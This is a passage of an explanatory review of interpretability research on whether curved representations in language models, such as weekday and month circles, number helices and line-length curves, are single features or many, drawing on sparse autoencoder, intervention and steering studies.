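| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
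| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The smaller dictionaries could use only 32 elements per text, while the largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller ones use 128 as well, the dip disappeared, so they suspect that much splitting results from allowing too few active elements. They also tested categories of places and of living things. On average, single elements identified both the broad and the narrow categories best in the two largest dictionaries.

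The pet example also shows that the argument depends on richness. If "pet" and "cat" always occurred in the same proportion, the two molecules would describe every text exactly, with fewer directions and fewer entries per text than the three atoms. Separating the atoms with a larger dictionary is useful only if their proportions vary or if "pet" occurs without either animal.

### Do the same directions keep appearing?

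The main tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 elements on about 90 million texts. They counted two elements from different dictionaries as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and allowed each element only one partner. An element is persistent if it has a match in every larger dictionary.

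| Dictionary size | Persistent, Gemini model | Persistent, Nemotron model | Matched after retraining, Gemini model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

The last column compares dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data from different random starting points. At 32,768 elements, nearly half of the elements change after retraining, which agrees with earlier findings that autoencoders are unstable. But the number of persistent elements in the Gemini model rises from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, as we would expect if larger dictionaries recovered more of a fixed list. The share of persistent elements at size 4,096 depends somewhat on how many elements may be active. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active elements instead of 32, the share was 59 and 64 per cent in the two models.

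Common elements were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. In the three largest dictionaries that could be compared with a larger one, when one persistent and one non-persistent element were picked at random, the persistent one was more common 80 to 92 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence for atoms than it seems, because training includes more examples of common directions, which could make them more reproducible even if there were no atoms.

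In another test, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 elements on different collections of texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the dictionary directions had matches across collections. For principal components, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero. But principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because when two of them explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can rotate both within their shared plane.

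The threshold of 0.7 excludes chance matches, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. But it allows matched directions to differ by up to about 45 degrees. If "pet" and "cat" are perpendicular, an equal mixture of them has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so a molecule can count as a persistent match for one of the atoms it later splits into.

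Elements that tile a circle could pass the test too. If one autoencoder spaces eight elements evenly around a circle and another spaces 16, every element of the first is within 11.25 degrees of one in the second, however the two sets are rotated. All eight would count as persistent, although no direction on the circle is special. Peng and colleagues also used a stricter rule that rejects a match if either element has another partner above the threshold, which would exclude the densely tiled circle. Under this rule, the share of directions matched across training data hardly changed, at 25 to 57 per cent, so dense tiling cannot explain most of these matches.

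Together, the tests are good evidence that autoencoders find many reproducible directions. They are weaker evidence about curves, because the percentages cover whole dictionaries, and elements on curves could be among the large share that does not persist. The results also come from embeddings of whole texts, not from the activations inside language models, which Peng and colleagues propose testing next.

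### Can the weekday circle meet the conditions?

Peng and colleagues do not check their conditions against a particular circle, but we can check them against the idealised week. Suppose the seven days are seven atoms in one plane. Monday and Wednesday, each at strength 1, add up to the same point as Tuesday at strength about 1.25, so the activation does not determine which days are present. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so when K is at least 2, the inequality allows at most two atoms in the plane. A full circle needs at least three if strengths cannot be negative.

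Atoms outside the plane do not solve the problem if the circle is centred on zero. If twelve months are evenly spaced on such a circle, January is opposite July, so their vectors add up to zero. Suppose one weighted set of atoms adds up to January and another adds up to July. Together, the two sets contain at most 2K atoms with positive strengths, and their weighted sum is zero, which the inequality forbids.

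A circle whose plane misses the origin can satisfy the inequality. The weekday representation in GPT-2 is roughly a cone, and at full strength its points have coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, 1). Three atoms along the almost perpendicular directions (2, 0, 1), (−1, 1.73, 1) and (−1, −1.73, 1) form a triangle around this circle. Monday, at (1, 0, 1), is two-thirds of the first vector plus one-sixth of each of the others, and every other day is also a non-negative mixture of the three.

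But this description is not unique, because we can rotate the triangle to any angle and get three other atoms that work just as well. The uniqueness theorem does not apply, because richness would require texts in which one of the three atoms occurs without the other two, and there is no such text for any day. So a circle in a plane violates the inequality, while a conical one can satisfy it even when no particular set of atoms is the right one.

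The strongest argument for seven separate day atoms is that the days do not lie near a plane or a cone. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted Mistral 7B's representations of the days of the week and the months in three dimensions. The loops, which had looked circular in two dimensions, bent up and down through the third. If the seven directions are linearly independent, the problem of overlapping days disappears.

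Richness would still require texts that combine days such as Monday and Thursday in endlessly varied proportions. Such mixtures are hard to imagine in the activation at the single word "Monday", where Engels and colleagues found the circle, but more plausible in the embedding of a whole text, which may mention several days. Even so, the condition covers every combination of K atoms, however unrelated, so real texts can satisfy it only approximately. It also excludes hierarchies, since no text is about cats without being about pets. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version of the recovery principle for hierarchies and acknowledge that the atoms' directions are then not strictly unique, though the set of texts that activate each atom is still fixed.

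### A loop traced by twelve elements

In an appendix on manifolds, Peng and colleagues show that a loop can appear in the strengths of autoencoder elements alone. They embedded the 366 dates of a leap year as short strings such as "February 29" and selected twelve month-related elements from the largest Gemini dictionary. They then represented each date by the strengths of those twelve elements. The principal components of these strengths showed a loop like the one in the original embeddings, even though the calculation ignored the elements' directions. Eight colour-related elements gave a similar result for 374 colours written as hexadecimal codes.

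Even twelve perpendicular month directions can produce a ring if the strengths of neighbouring months rise and fall together. The atomic theory is therefore compatible with curved shapes.

However, the result does not show that the curve is built from one-dimensional atoms, because an autoencoder that tiles a continuous curve also produces elements whose strengths rise and fall in sequence, and plotting those strengths would recover the curve. Peng and colleagues also chose the elements and filtered the colours by inspection, and compared plots without measuring how much of the original geometry the few elements preserve.

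The colour elements also respond to colour words in several languages and to paintings, which were not part of the autoencoder's training data, so they probably don't just detect patterns in the codes. But this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because tiles would generalise the same way if the embedding model used one colour curve for codes, words and pictures.

Applying their stability tests to the elements on one curve could distinguish the explanations. Atoms should stay in place as dictionaries grow, while tiles should become more numerous and shift between training runs. Months are a poor test case because language already divides the year into twelve named parts. Hue would be more informative because its continuous range leaves more freedom in where to place the elements.

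### How word statistics produce circles

Correlations between months have a plausible source in ordinary text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words appear near each other. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the relevant quantity is approximately

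M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

Simple word-embedding models arrange word vectors so that the dot product of any two approximates a number that is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance predicts.

For the months, M_ij depends mainly on the interval between them. January relates to March much as June relates to August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and they prove that it makes the principal components of the embeddings sine and cosine waves. If x is the time of year, running from −1 to 1, a month has the coordinates

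(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

The leading pair goes round once a year and forms the familiar circle, while the later pairs go round two or more times a year and add ripples.

They found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. In that case, for a large number of evenly spaced points, the squared size of the n-th pair is

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ measures how slowly the co-occurrence falls. It follows from this formula that the leading circle never contains more than 6/π², or about 61 per cent, of the variance. The remaining components are part of the shape and not noise, as Olah suspected.

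The ripples also help the atomic theory. If σ corresponds to six months and the embedding keeps every pair, the twelve month vectors are linearly independent, even though neighbouring months have a cosine similarity of 0.89. The combination that comes closest to cancelling, with alternating plus and minus signs, still has a quarter of the length it would have if the months were perpendicular. The months can therefore look like a circle in their first two components and still satisfy the inequality of Peng and colleagues with γ = 0.25.

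The predicted shapes matched well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of a large language model. Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence that mentions two months, and the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate dimension. They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects the frequencies of many other words. For example, January and February would remain close because both occur near words about winter.

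The co-occurrence explanation can support counting a circle as one feature or as many. It makes the circle weaker evidence that a model treats the week or the year as a unit, because co-occurrence would produce the shape even if no later layer used it. But the hidden variable that generates the pattern is a single quantity, and both the names of the twelve months and the words around them depend on it.

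*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other kinds of symmetry. When a group of transformations leaves the statistics of a family of words unchanged, the theory builds the embeddings from that group's irreducible representations, the smallest sets of coordinates that the transformations mix only with each other. Symmetry under shifting the calendar by a month gives the sine and cosine pairs. Symmetry under rotations of a sphere gives spherical harmonics, the equivalent waves on a sphere. The paper uses these to explain how language models represent the positions of objects in the sky.

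These components give another way to count. Apart from their average, twelve evenly spaced months have up to eleven dimensions, which the symmetry divides into five pairs and a single coordinate that alternates from month to month. The symmetry doesn't fix the axes within each pair. It also doesn't make the pairs the right units, because a shift of the calendar maps the set of twelve month directions onto itself, so the symmetry is also consistent with one direction per month. The statistics don't distinguish these two descriptions either, because they determine the distances between the months, which both descriptions reproduce.

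### Arches and ripples in plots

Some curves in a plot come from sequences with a beginning and an end, such as the years of a century, rather than from cycles. Karkada and colleagues show that if nearby years occur together more often than distant ones, the years' principal components are again waves. The first component rises from the earliest year to the latest. The second has to be uncorrelated with the first, and the smoothest curve that does this rises towards the middle and then falls. Plotting one component against the other produces an arch.

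Ecologists call this the horseshoe effect. It appears when they plot sites along a gradient, such as altitude, by the species found there. The arch can make the two ends look related even when they have nothing in common. Each later component oscillates faster, although nothing in the sequence repeats. Counting these components as separate periodic features would be a mistake, since they all describe the same curve.

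At least part of the arch comes from the representation rather than the method. If the years lay on a straight line in activation space, only one component would have any variance, so a second component shows that the representation curves. But the shape of the curve may reflect only how similarity declines with distance, and an arch alone is not evidence that the model represents a cycle.

Principal components can also show a perfect circle that accounts for little of the variance in the data. Suppose twelve months have perpendicular directions, and each month activates its own at strength 1 and those of its two neighbours at strength 0.3. The first two principal components show twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, which accounts for 40 per cent of the variance. If we reduce the neighbours' strength to 0.01, the first two components still show a perfect circle, but it accounts for only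 19 per cent. Any two components would account for 18 per cent if all eleven had equal variance.

Noise would destroy such a faint pattern in real data, but the example shows why researchers cannot use a two-dimensional plot alone to tell seven or twelve nearly separate directions from a real circle in a plane. They also need to report how much of the variance the plot captures and what the remaining components look like.

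### Continuity and special directions

Olah, in Anthropic's July 2024 update, accepts that any multidimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones. He suggests two questions for deciding whether that description is natural, one of which is whether the representation is continuous. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that a single feature covers the whole range. The shifts that Engels and colleagues observed for phrases such as "very late on Monday" are evidence of this kind.

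However, a list of atoms can also produce points in between. A model with separate Tuesday and Wednesday atoms could represent the midnight between them by activating both at half strength, which gives a point exactly between the two. In a flat circle, this mixture has the same direction as the point halfway along the arc. The mixture is shorter, but by Olah's own condition, length represents intensity, not meaning.

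The test is more informative in more dimensions. A mixture of two atoms always lies in the plane they span, while a curve with ripples can leave that plane between one day or month and the next. Under the exponential pattern that Karkada and colleagues describe, with σ again equal to six months, a point halfway between January and February would have about a quarter of its length outside the plane of the two months. If activations for dates at the end of January had such a component, month atoms alone could not account for them. A defender of atoms could add another atom for the end of January, but doing this for every stretch of the calendar would turn the list back into a tiling.

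Olah also asks whether some directions on the manifold are privileged. No direction is privileged in the idealised circle, but in a real model some may be, because they correspond to common words, because activations cluster around them, or because autoencoders find them in every training run. The persistence tests of Peng and colleagues come closest to measuring this, and most of their reproducible elements may well correspond to privileged directions. For example, an element that responds to trigonometric half-angle identities can be described without a manifold.

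The two properties can also occur together. Colours vary continuously, yet languages have a few common names for them, and a model could represent both the continuum and the named points. Modell and colleagues cover all these cases by defining a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two. Under this definition, an atom has a single value, breeds of dog might form a tree, and the days of the year form a loop.

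This definition tests whether the model preserves the set's structure. Modell and colleagues ordered the twentieth-century years in GPT-2 by following the curve from 1900, and the result matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. This is strong evidence that the years form one ordered curve. Their basic requirement is a continuous one-to-one correspondence between values and directions. It is much less demanding for the days of the week, because any assignment of the seven days to seven different directions satisfies it, including one that scrambles their order.

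### Is any list canonical?

A list of features would be canonical if it were the natural one to use with any tool and for any purpose. Everyday concepts give little reason to expect such a list, because "dog" may be one concept or a collection of breeds, depending on the purpose. Good reconstruction alone cannot show that a list is canonical, because a dictionary of unlimited size could store one direction for every text in its training data and reconstruct them all perfectly without revealing anything they have in common.

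The atomic theory has an answer to both points. The strengths and combinations of atoms vary too much for a dictionary of memorised texts to describe new cases exactly, so under the theory's conditions a single list is the most efficient. But if a researcher accepts a small error, or if some features almost always occur together, several lists may be about equally good.

Peng and colleagues go further and speculate that different models might share the same atoms and differ only in the directions they assign to them. They compared which texts activated each element in the largest dictionaries for their two embedding models. About 11,000 of the 131,072 elements (8 per cent) had a partner whose activations correlated with theirs at 0.7 or more, and 27,000 (21 per cent) had one at 0.5 or more. The search may have missed some pairs, and chance would not produce thousands of shared features, but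 most elements in either dictionary are still specific to one model.

For curves, the main limitation of the uniqueness theorem is that it compares only dictionaries of single directions. It can show that one list of directions is better than all the others, but not that directions are better units than planes or curves. A hundred atoms for the years of a century might be the most efficient list of directions and still take longer to describe than one curve with the date as its coordinate. A theorem that could settle the question would have to compare both kinds of unit by the same measure, and Peng and colleagues have not proved one.

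## Does the model compute with the shape as a whole?

Under a functional criterion, the number of features depends on how later layers use the representation, which the statistical indices don't measure. The representation is one feature if later layers use its geometry as a unit, and many if they use its directions separately. To apply the criterion, researchers have to change the representation and observe what the rest of the model does.

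### A network that rotates a circle

The clearest case comes from a small transformer trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round to zero at a fixed limit. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* explains, the network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

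On the idealised week, Tuesday is at 51.4 degrees and a delay of three days is a turn of 154.3 degrees. The formulas give 205.7 degrees, which is Friday, and a sum that goes past Sunday wraps round without a special rule. Each new coordinate depends on both old ones, so a part of the network that read only the cosine could not do the addition. A network with seven separate day features could instead use a table of all 49 combinations of day and delay.

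The criterion can give different answers for different later parts of the model. Suppose another part only has to detect the weekend. The dot product with the direction halfway between Saturday and Sunday is 0.90 for those two days and at most 0.22 for the others, so comparing it to a threshold is enough. This part would use only a single direction, even though the addition would use the circle as a unit.

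### Moving the day in Mistral and Llama

Engels and colleagues looked for this kind of use in large models. They wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" for every combination of a weekday and a delay of one to seven days, and similar prompts for months. The table shows how many prompts each model answered correctly.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
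| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has circles for days and months but cannot do the calendar sums, so a clean circle does not imply that a model calculates with it. Guessing would get about 7 of the day sums and 12 of the month sums right. Mistral and Llama had only trivial accuracy when the same sums were written as plain modular arithmetic.

To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circle, Engels and colleagues first fitted a "circular probe", a linear map from the five leading principal components of the activation at the day's token to the day's point on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they replaced the activation's coordinates in the circle's plane with Thursday's. They also set everything outside that plane to its average over all prompts, in case the model kept a second copy of the day elsewhere, so only the two coordinates in the plane carried any information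 about the day.

In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than replacing the five principal components and leaving the rest alone. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. So the plane contains enough information for later layers to identify the starting day. The experiment doesn't show that the models normally rely on the plane alone, because the averaging removed any other source of that information.

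The fitted probe is also more flexible than it looks. Seven points vary in at most six dimensions, and the probe could use five. If the days had seven perpendicular directions, a probe could find a plane in which they lay roughly on a circle in almost any order we chose, and moving the activation in that plane would still favour the intended day. The probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the calendar order matters.

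A second experiment mostly removes this doubt. Clustering autoencoder elements had already produced a weekday plane in layer 8 of Mistral, using no information about the order of the days. Engels and colleagues fitted a circle inside that plane and repeated the intervention. They measured the average difference between the logits (the model's raw scores) of the original answer and the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. In layer 8, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.01 and the fitted probe gave −2.58. When they applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted probe had no effect (0.03).

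### Points between the days

Neither experiment shows that the model uses the space between the days. The sweep over angles and distances in layer 5 of Mistral did place the activation where no weekday normally lies, and the answer still depended mainly on the angle.

But seven separate day detectors would give the same result. Suppose each detector takes a dot product with its own day's direction, and the largest product determines the day. The plane then divides into seven wedges, with each point assigned to the day closest in angle, whatever its distance from the centre. To rule out separate detectors, the response would have to vary within a wedge, and a later calculation would have to use that variation.

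The phrases "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" test the relevant part of the circle. Their activations shifted towards the neighbouring days, as did those of phrases with "morning" and "evening". However, Engels and colleagues only plotted these activations and did not intervene on them. The plot also comes from layer 30, whereas interventions on the day's token in the calendar task stopped having much effect around layer 17, so the continuity and the causal role were observed at different stages of the model.

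### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition gives a stricter test, because a hundred numbers constrain a shape far more than seven days do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion parameters on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation for a number a is close to a linear combination of nine quantities:

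a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows steadily, and each of the others repeats after T steps. With one period this would be an ordinary helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full shape a generalised helix. In the sum 27 + 35, the circle with period 10 turns by seven tenths of a turn and then five tenths, ending at two tenths, which gives the last digit of 62. The circle with period 100 ends at 62 hundredths.

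They tested the shape by patching. They ran the model on one sum, replaced the activation for its first number with either the real activation for a different number or an approximation to it, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Real activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
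| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Whether a is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solving x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix did better than the leading principal components, even though those capture the most variance by construction. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The weekday probe lacks this control. On three of the six tasks, though, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the models may represent numbers with further structure that isn't needed for addition.

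In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 carry the two helices to the last token. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle step uses the angle-addition formulas, but they could not isolate that calculation. Some small networks do modular addition on circles by a different method, the "pizza" algorithm, so finding circles before and after a step doesn't show how the network computes that step.

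The functional criterion also leaves unclear how many features the helix would be. Rotating a circle requires both of its coordinates but none of the other circles. For example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so the circle with period 10 is enough to compute it. This favours counting the helix as a line and several circles rather than as one feature. For whole numbers, the circle with period 2 is only two opposite points, so one direction is enough to represent it.

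### August plus six is fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions by adding numbers rather than by rotating its circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then maps 14 to February. It uses the same base-10 mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, with number features whose periods include 2, 5 and 10. The months lie on a circle at the input token, and the answer returns to a circular form in late layers, but the model does not do the addition in between on a circle with twelve positions.

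The errors fit this account. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested the same model with larger delays. When the month's number plus the delay was at most 12, every answer was right, but accuracy over all sums up to 96 was only 36.3 per cent. On a twelve-month circle, delays of 30 months and six months are the same turn, so a model that rotated the circle should handle both equally well once it had converted the delay into an angle. A model that adds first has to learn separately that 38 means February. The errors alone would not settle the matter, because the model might instead be failing to convert large delays into angles.

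This doesn't contradict the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who worked with Mistral and the slightly older Llama 3 8B. Moving the activation from August to October changes the first number in the sum from 8 to 10, which changes the answer. The intervention shows that the circle determines which month enters the calculation, but it would give the same result whether the model then rotated the circle or looked up a number.

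This matters a great deal for whether the circle counts as one feature or twelve. If the model uses the circle only to identify the month, twelve separate month features would work just as well for the later layers. The shape may then be a by-product of the word statistics that Karkada and colleagues describe, while the model calculates with circles of a different period.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

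*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of a model computing with a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, compare that with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. In the paper's main example, lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word and its punctuation need ten more, so the model should predict a line break.

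Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations for each character count. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variance takes six dimensions. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (where 1 would be perfect), so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction.

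They also trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 10 million dictionary elements and found ten that respond to the character count. One is active when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Usually two are active at a time. Together the ten reproduce the whole curve closely, with slight kinks near each element's direction.

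When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional subspace, the model's predictions got much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. In the example, replacing the position in the subspace with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. These results show that the subspace affects the model's predictions, much as the weekday experiments do for the circle. The study then examines how particular attention heads use the curve.

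An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and an earlier token's activation by another. The dot product of the results determines how much the head draws on the earlier token. The current token's activation represents the character count, and the activation at the preceding line break represents the width of the previous line. These representations lie on similar curves. In some heads, the matrices rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the dot product high when the line is nearly full.

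A simplified version with both quantities on a circle shows why this works. Suppose that each extra character turns the point by a small angle θ, and the head turns the count by five further steps. The dot product of a count c and a width w is then

cos(θ(w − c − 5))

The head's score is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. If the character count and line width were both lengths along a single direction, the head could only multiply them. A count of 45 would then score 2,250 with a width of 50 and 4,500 with a width of 100, so the score would be higher for the line with more room left.

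This argument alone doesn't require a curve. If the model stored each number n as the point (1, n), a head could compute c − w exactly, and that score rises steadily towards the end of any line. The model needs the curve for resolution. To keep 150 positions on a straight line far enough apart to withstand noise, it would need very long vectors, and transformers rescale long vectors. A curve that bends through six dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors have similar lengths.

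One boundary head isn't precise enough, since the first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets provide the missing precision, and their outputs add up to a new curve that represents the number of characters remaining. Near the end of the model, the representations of this number and of the next word's length are only slightly curved and lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. In real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

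### Ten features or one curve?

Gurnee and colleagues think that two descriptions of the character count are valid. In the discrete description, the count depends on which of ten features are active and how strongly, and a boundary head's weights determine how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature. In the geometric description, the count is a position on a single curve, which the head rotates.

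The researchers first tried to explain the task with probes and patching, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they had not separated the line's width from the current count. The dictionary elements led them to the right quantities without anyone having to guess them first. They used only the discrete reading for the more semantic steps, such as predicting the next word.

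The curve made the calculation easier to understand. Describing a boundary head with ten features on each side leaves 100 interactions to explain, and listing them does not show why they follow a regular pattern. The rotation explains all of them at once. The curve also led Gurnee and colleagues to a correct prediction. After finding one boundary head, they inferred that there had to be others, because a single head could not produce enough curvature in its output. They call the added complexity of an explanation that leaves out such structure a "complexity tax".

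The functional criterion is harder to apply here than to a lookup table. A linear map acts on a whole subspace by acting on each direction in it, so every rotation of the curve is also a set of interactions between elements. The regularity of those interactions favours the curve as an explanation. If each pair of elements had its own unrelated weight, the curve would add nothing to the explanation. In the last step, where a flat boundary separates the cases, the model needs only one combination of the two quantities, and the curvature matters little.

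The ten elements are also evidence about whether curves consist of fixed atoms. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the character counts in much the same way, with the same slowly widening ranges, so Gurnee and colleagues describe the division as "in some sense canonical". Atoms should be stable in this way, but tiles could be too in this case, because a line has a beginning. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the beginning fixes the position of the first element and thereby the rest. They also saw some elements split into ones that cover the same counts but prefer lines of different widths.

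### Steering along the curve

Another way to test a shape is to move an activation gradually and observe what the model does along the way. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer to questions about weekdays, months, letters or ages, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then compared moving from one answer to another along the curve with moving in a straight line.

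Along the curve, the probability moved steadily through the values in between, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". To measure how natural the outputs were, they drew a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities. This curve also follows the calendar order, because when the right answer is Friday, most of the remaining probability goes to days such as Thursday and Saturday. The first two columns of the table show how far the outputs strayed from the second curve over the whole route, so lower values mean more natural outputs.

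| Task | Distance, curve | Distance, straight line | Fit of reverse search, curve | Fit of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

These distances are weaker evidence for a single feature than they seem. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model will almost certainly answer Tuesday and Wednesday along the way. Seven perpendicular day directions would produce the same contrast, because a straight line from Monday to Thursday would mix those two days without passing near the others, and the answer would jump from one to the other. A better test would compare the curve with a route of short straight segments from each day to the next. If the curve gave more natural outputs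 than the segments, the bend between the days would matter.

The reverse search in the last two columns depends less on the chosen route. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found were closer to the original curve than a straight line was. This agreement is informative because many different activations could produce the same output, though the search was limited to 32 directions in which the task's activations vary.

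Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the activations by the correct answer, not by the day in the question. Their curve is therefore probably the circular form that, according to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, appears after the model finishes adding. The experiments show how the model turns a position on the curve into an answer, but not how it calculates that position.

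Continuous quantities avoid the problem with Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley. Moving the network's activations along a curve for the car's position made the car travel smoothly up the hill, while moving them in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars halfway. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a language model's estimate of a distribution with a mean between 300 and 700. Steering in a straight line gave predictions far from any distribution of the intended width, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

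In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues gave a language model random walks over a 5-by-5 grid with an arbitrary word for each cell. The activations formed a curved surface, and moving along one of its coordinates changed the row but not the column. Although the surface is one shape, the row and column can be changed separately, so by the functional criterion we could reasonably count two features, as we could for latitude and longitude when a task needs only one of them.

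All these curves require knowing the order of the values in advance. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed cycle or sequence. The method reliably reached the intended answer on four arithmetic tasks. Its routes were more natural than other methods' routes only on tasks with few possible answers, so finding the shape without help is still harder when there are many values.

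Curved steering can also succeed for reasons other than a single curved feature. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested a non-linear steering method on a small Llama model, using data about corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction). The method beat straight-line steering in some cases, partly because the best steering direction varied across regions of the activation space. A single curved feature could cause that variation, but so could several ordinary features that matter in different kinds of text.

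### How far can interventions settle the count?

Most of these experiments put the model into states that it would not reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods do this. Some of these states are harmless, but others can trigger behaviour that plays no part in the model's normal operation. Averaging out everything except the weekday plane and placing an activation at the centre of the circle both carry this risk. The odd results of straight-line steering may likewise show only what a model does with activations that never normally occur.

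A more general problem arises when researchers can choose how to read the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined the kind of replacement test that Csordás and colleagues ran on recurrent networks. In this test, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if swapping the coordinates assigned to one of the algorithm's variables changes the network's answer as the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually pick out those coordinates with a rotation, but the underlying theory doesn't require one.

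Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it if any invertible transformation is allowed. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation can produce each output. A sufficiently complicated transformation can then do the computation that the test credits to the network, by identifying the whole input, computing what the algorithm would do and selecting an activation that gives the required answer.

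Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. With a flexible transformation, language models with random weights passed the test 100 per cent of the time, although they could not do the task. A smaller network with random weights passed more than 80 per cent of the time on a different task. The theorem does not guarantee success on new inputs, but the researchers measured these rates on examples they had kept out of training.

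Simple transformations were much more discriminating. In the largest model tested on the sentences, a 410-million-parameter model, rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. This supports the weekday, helix and line-breaking experiments, which all read or change the activations through linear subspaces. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that there is no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Like Olah, it counts the weekday circles as linear.

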